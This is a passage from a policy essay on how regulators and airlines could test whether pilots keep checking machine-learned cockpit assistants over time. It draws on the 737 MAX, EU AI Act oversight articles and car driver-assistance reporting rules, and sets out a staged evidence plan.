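HAIKU, the European project behind the startle and rerouting assistants, produced a method for checking such designs early. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a human-factors specialist leads a small team that includes the design's owner, an AI developer and at least one operational user who has tried the system in a simulation or mock-up. The team answers 160 questions on matters such as trust, teamwork and what happens when the AI fails. It also maps what the person and the AI do at each step, then works through possible failures. Each analysis typically takes one to five days.

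The team applied the method to an assistant that tells airport controllers the order in which aircraft should use a runway. The team found, for example, that a controller who takes over during a shift needs a short briefing on the assistant. One of the 160 questions was whether anyone had evaluated fatigue from sustained interaction with the AI. The team marked it not applicable because the task required no sustained performance. That reason is debatable, since the tool updates the runway order on a controller's screen in real time.

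The method is quick and can catch problems while they are easy to fix. Experienced users may also predict how colleagues will behave after a year, but the team cannot check those predictions in five days.

| | Repeated exposure | Pilots from ordinary service | Data after entry into service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 25.1302 and the older guidance | No minimum | Agreed case by case | Left to other aviation rules |
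| EASA's AI framework, as outlined in September 2026 | No minimum stated | Not specified | Yes, mainly on the AI |
| HAIKU's review method | No | At least one operational user | No, the reviews take place during design |

### The 737 MAX and untested assumptions

Approval can depend on an assumption about crews that nobody has properly tested. MCAS, a conventional automated flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, could repeatedly push the plane's nose down if a single sensor gave a false reading. This happened on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

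The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the approval process in a 2019 report. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it promptly with the trim controls and a standard procedure. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the sensor failure that would cause it, so the test pilots did not have to deal with the other warnings that the failure set off. Crews in service had to deal with those warnings too, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

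This was a failure to test an assumption, not a case of long-term adaptation. The crews had not become complacent about MCAS through months of use, and Boeing had left it out of their manuals. A single, more realistic simulator session could have exposed the problem. A safety case for an assistant may assume that pilots check every recommendation, but that assumption takes longer to test because pilots may check every one in the first week and no longer do so by the sixth month.

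### Reporting duties for cars

Rules for driver assistance require more data from cars in service. UN Regulation No. 171, which entered into force in September 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. Cars with these systems must monitor whether the driver is engaged and warn her if she isn't. After approval, manufacturers must monitor how the systems perform on the road and report safety-relevant events to the approval authority.

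The United States doesn't apply UN vehicle regulations. It has relied on an order from NHTSA, its road-safety regulator, under which manufacturers report crashes that happen while partial automation is on or within 30 seconds of its use. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*, manufacturers had to report the most serious crashes within a day. The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to replace it with a permanent rule.

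Reports of crashes and other serious events can mislead regulators about how drivers adapt. In the month-long Tesla study, escalated reminders became rarer while silent ones became more frequent. If a manufacturer reported only the escalated reminders, its drivers would seem to be growing more attentive. Regulators would learn more from the rates of both kinds of reminder per 1,000 miles, broken down by how long each driver had used the system.

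### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Article 72 requires companies to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. Neither article specifies a test of whether people still oversee a system as closely after six months as they did at first.

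Awareness of automation bias may not be enough either. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses judged how worried to be about intensive care patients. They performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. Participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, so a general warning about automation bias might not have helped them. The researchers who ran the experiment criticise Article 14 for requiring human oversight without examining how AI changes human decisions.

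An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

Little of the Act applies directly to aircraft. Article 108 changes the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules on AI must take account of Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal in response to that section. The section contains Article 14 but not Article 72, so whether the maker of a cockpit assistant has to monitor how pilots use it will depend mostly on EASA's own rules. The Act applies to cars in a similarly indirect way.

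### A staged evidence plan

The following plan illustrates how a company and a regulator could collect the missing evidence. It is for a machine-learned assistant that pilots would use on almost every flight and that recommends when to begin a descent. All the numbers are invented.

| Stage | Measure | Comparison | Result that halts expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-visit trial: airline pilots spend a day in a simulator | Safe descents when the advice is good, mediocre and wrong | Pilots without the assistant in the same scenarios | Wrong advice makes assisted pilots less safe than unaided ones by more than an agreed margin |
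| Repeated sessions: ten simulator visits over six months | Share of wrong advice that pilots reject, and their first descent after losing the assistant | First-time users for assisted work, and pilots who never had the assistant for unaided work | The data cannot rule out a drop of more than 10 percentage points in either measure |
| Limited release: 20 aircraft at one airline for six months | Checking on ordinary flights, late descents and unaided simulator checks | Crews at the airline who will get the assistant later | Checking falls below the level that the safety case assumes, unaided results fall below the agreed limit, or the assistant contributes to a serious event |
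| Wider release: more airlines, in steps | The same measures, by months of use | New users of the same version, and crews still waiting for it | Practised users breach a limit from the limited release |

The single-visit trial has to include wrong advice because average results can hide the damage that wrong advice does, as the experiment with the nurses showed. The airline should also select the pilots for the trial at random instead of using volunteers.

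In the repeated sessions, some pilots would get the assistant late and others would lose it early, as in Wang and Baiocchi's double wedge. For the limited release, the airline should assign the assistant by crew base. If it assigned the assistant by aircraft, most pilots would alternate between flying with and without it, and nobody would adapt fully.

The wording of the halting rule determines whether a company benefits from running too small a trial. Suppose 60 practised and 60 first-time users each receive one wrong recommendation, and 42 in each group reject it. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups is about 16 percentage points either side of zero. A rule that stops expansion only when the data show a drop would let the company proceed, even though practised users might reject wrong advice 16 points less often. If the company must instead show that any drop is no more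 than 10 points, it needs about 160 users in each group, and even that is enough only if practised users do as well as first-time users.

Unaided checks need not be expensive, because airline pilots already return to the simulator for regular training and tests. An instructor could switch the assistant off without warning during one descent and score the pilot's first attempt. The airline would again have to test all pilots or a random sample. It should keep the scores out of individual performance reviews. Otherwise, pilots will practise for the check and the results will no longer reflect their ordinary skill.

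Whether pilots check recommendations is harder to measure on ordinary flights. The software could record whether a pilot opened the page that explains a recommendation, but pilots might learn to open it without reading it, as drivers learned to nudge the wheel. Occasional observers in the cockpit could help, though pilots check more carefully when someone is watching. Inserting an occasional wrong recommendation into a routine simulator session measures checking more directly and puts nobody at risk.

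The wider release has to proceed in steps because a small release reveals little about rare events. Twenty aircraft that each make five flights a day for 180 days complete 18,000 flights. If none of those flights has a serious event, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is 3/18,000, or one event in 6,000 flights. If the airline industry then equipped 500 aircraft at once, the same bound would allow about three serious events a week. With 40 aircraft, it would allow about one a month.

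### Repeating tests after an update

Results from all four stages apply only to the version that pilots used, so the regulator needs a rule for deciding which updates require new tests. Without one, a supplier that changes its model every three months will either test continuously or never retest.

One way to check an update is to run the old and new versions on the same recorded flights and compare their recommendations. Suppose they differ on 100 of 5,000 flights, and experts judge the new recommendation better on 90 of them and worse on 10. The new version is more accurate on average, but the 10 flights may be of a kind that the old version handled so well that pilots stopped checking its recommendations. AI Frontiers notes that updates that fix a known fault can also introduce new ones.

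The company should then repeat a simulator session with practised users and include the situations where the new version does worse. First-time users have no habits from the old version, so they can't replace practised users in this test. If practised users catch as many of the new errors as beginners do, the release can continue. If they catch fewer, the airline should brief its pilots on the change and test them again before installing the update.

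Apart from spelling corrections, changes to the display need a test even if the recommendations stay the same, because a new default or a shorter confirmation step can affect how carefully people check them. The company should also repeat the unaided check if an update lets the assistant take over a task pilots used to do themselves.

Existing certification practice could make some updates look safer than they are. The FAA allows a company to argue that a system resembles one the agency has already approved, but warns companies to use that argument carefully. Two versions of a machine-learned assistant can have identical screens and functions but fail in different situations. A claim that two assistants are similar should therefore cover their errors as well as their design.

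A change in use should also trigger new tests, even if the software has not changed. If crews check the assistant less than the safety case assumes, the evidence for the approval no longer describes how they work. The same applies when an airline with less experienced pilots or more difficult routes adopts the assistant.

### Delay and public exposure

The strict version of this plan takes more than a year, and if the assistant works, errors it would have prevented may harm people in the meantime. But a limited release exposes passengers to an assistant whose long-term effects nobody knows, and unlike volunteers in a trial, the passengers have not agreed to take part.

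Both concerns can be put into one comparison. Let B be the number of serious errors that a year of full use would prevent if the assistant works, H the number it would add if pilots adapt badly, and p the probability that it works. For the year in question, holding back most of the release prevents more errors than it costs when

(1 − p) × H > p × B

If an assistant would prevent 40 errors when it works and add 40 when it fails, delay is better only if the assistant is more likely to fail than to work. If failure would add 200 errors instead, delay is better whenever the probability that the assistant works is below 83%. The argument for delay is therefore strong for an assistant that might fail badly in an emergency and weak for one whose failures cause minor inconvenience.

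The comparison omits two drawbacks of releasing an assistant to everyone at once. No crews would be left without it, so researchers couldn't fairly compare crews with and without it to learn whether it works. Withdrawing it also may not restore the previous level of safety, at least at first, if pilots have lost practice. Both are reasons for more caution than the formula suggests, especially when a company can't easily reverse the release.

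A company can shorten the delay and still make the comparison. During the repeated simulator sessions, it could also run the assistant on airline flights, recording its recommendations without showing them to pilots. The company would learn how often the assistant is wrong in real operations, and passengers would face no added risk from its advice. It would still have to show crews the recommendations to find out how they adapt in service. The limited release could begin on routes where a late descent wastes fuel but doesn't endanger the flight, with both pilots still responsible for the usual checks. Starting there reduces the risk to passengers, but the airline would need separate evidence before using the assistant at mountain airports.
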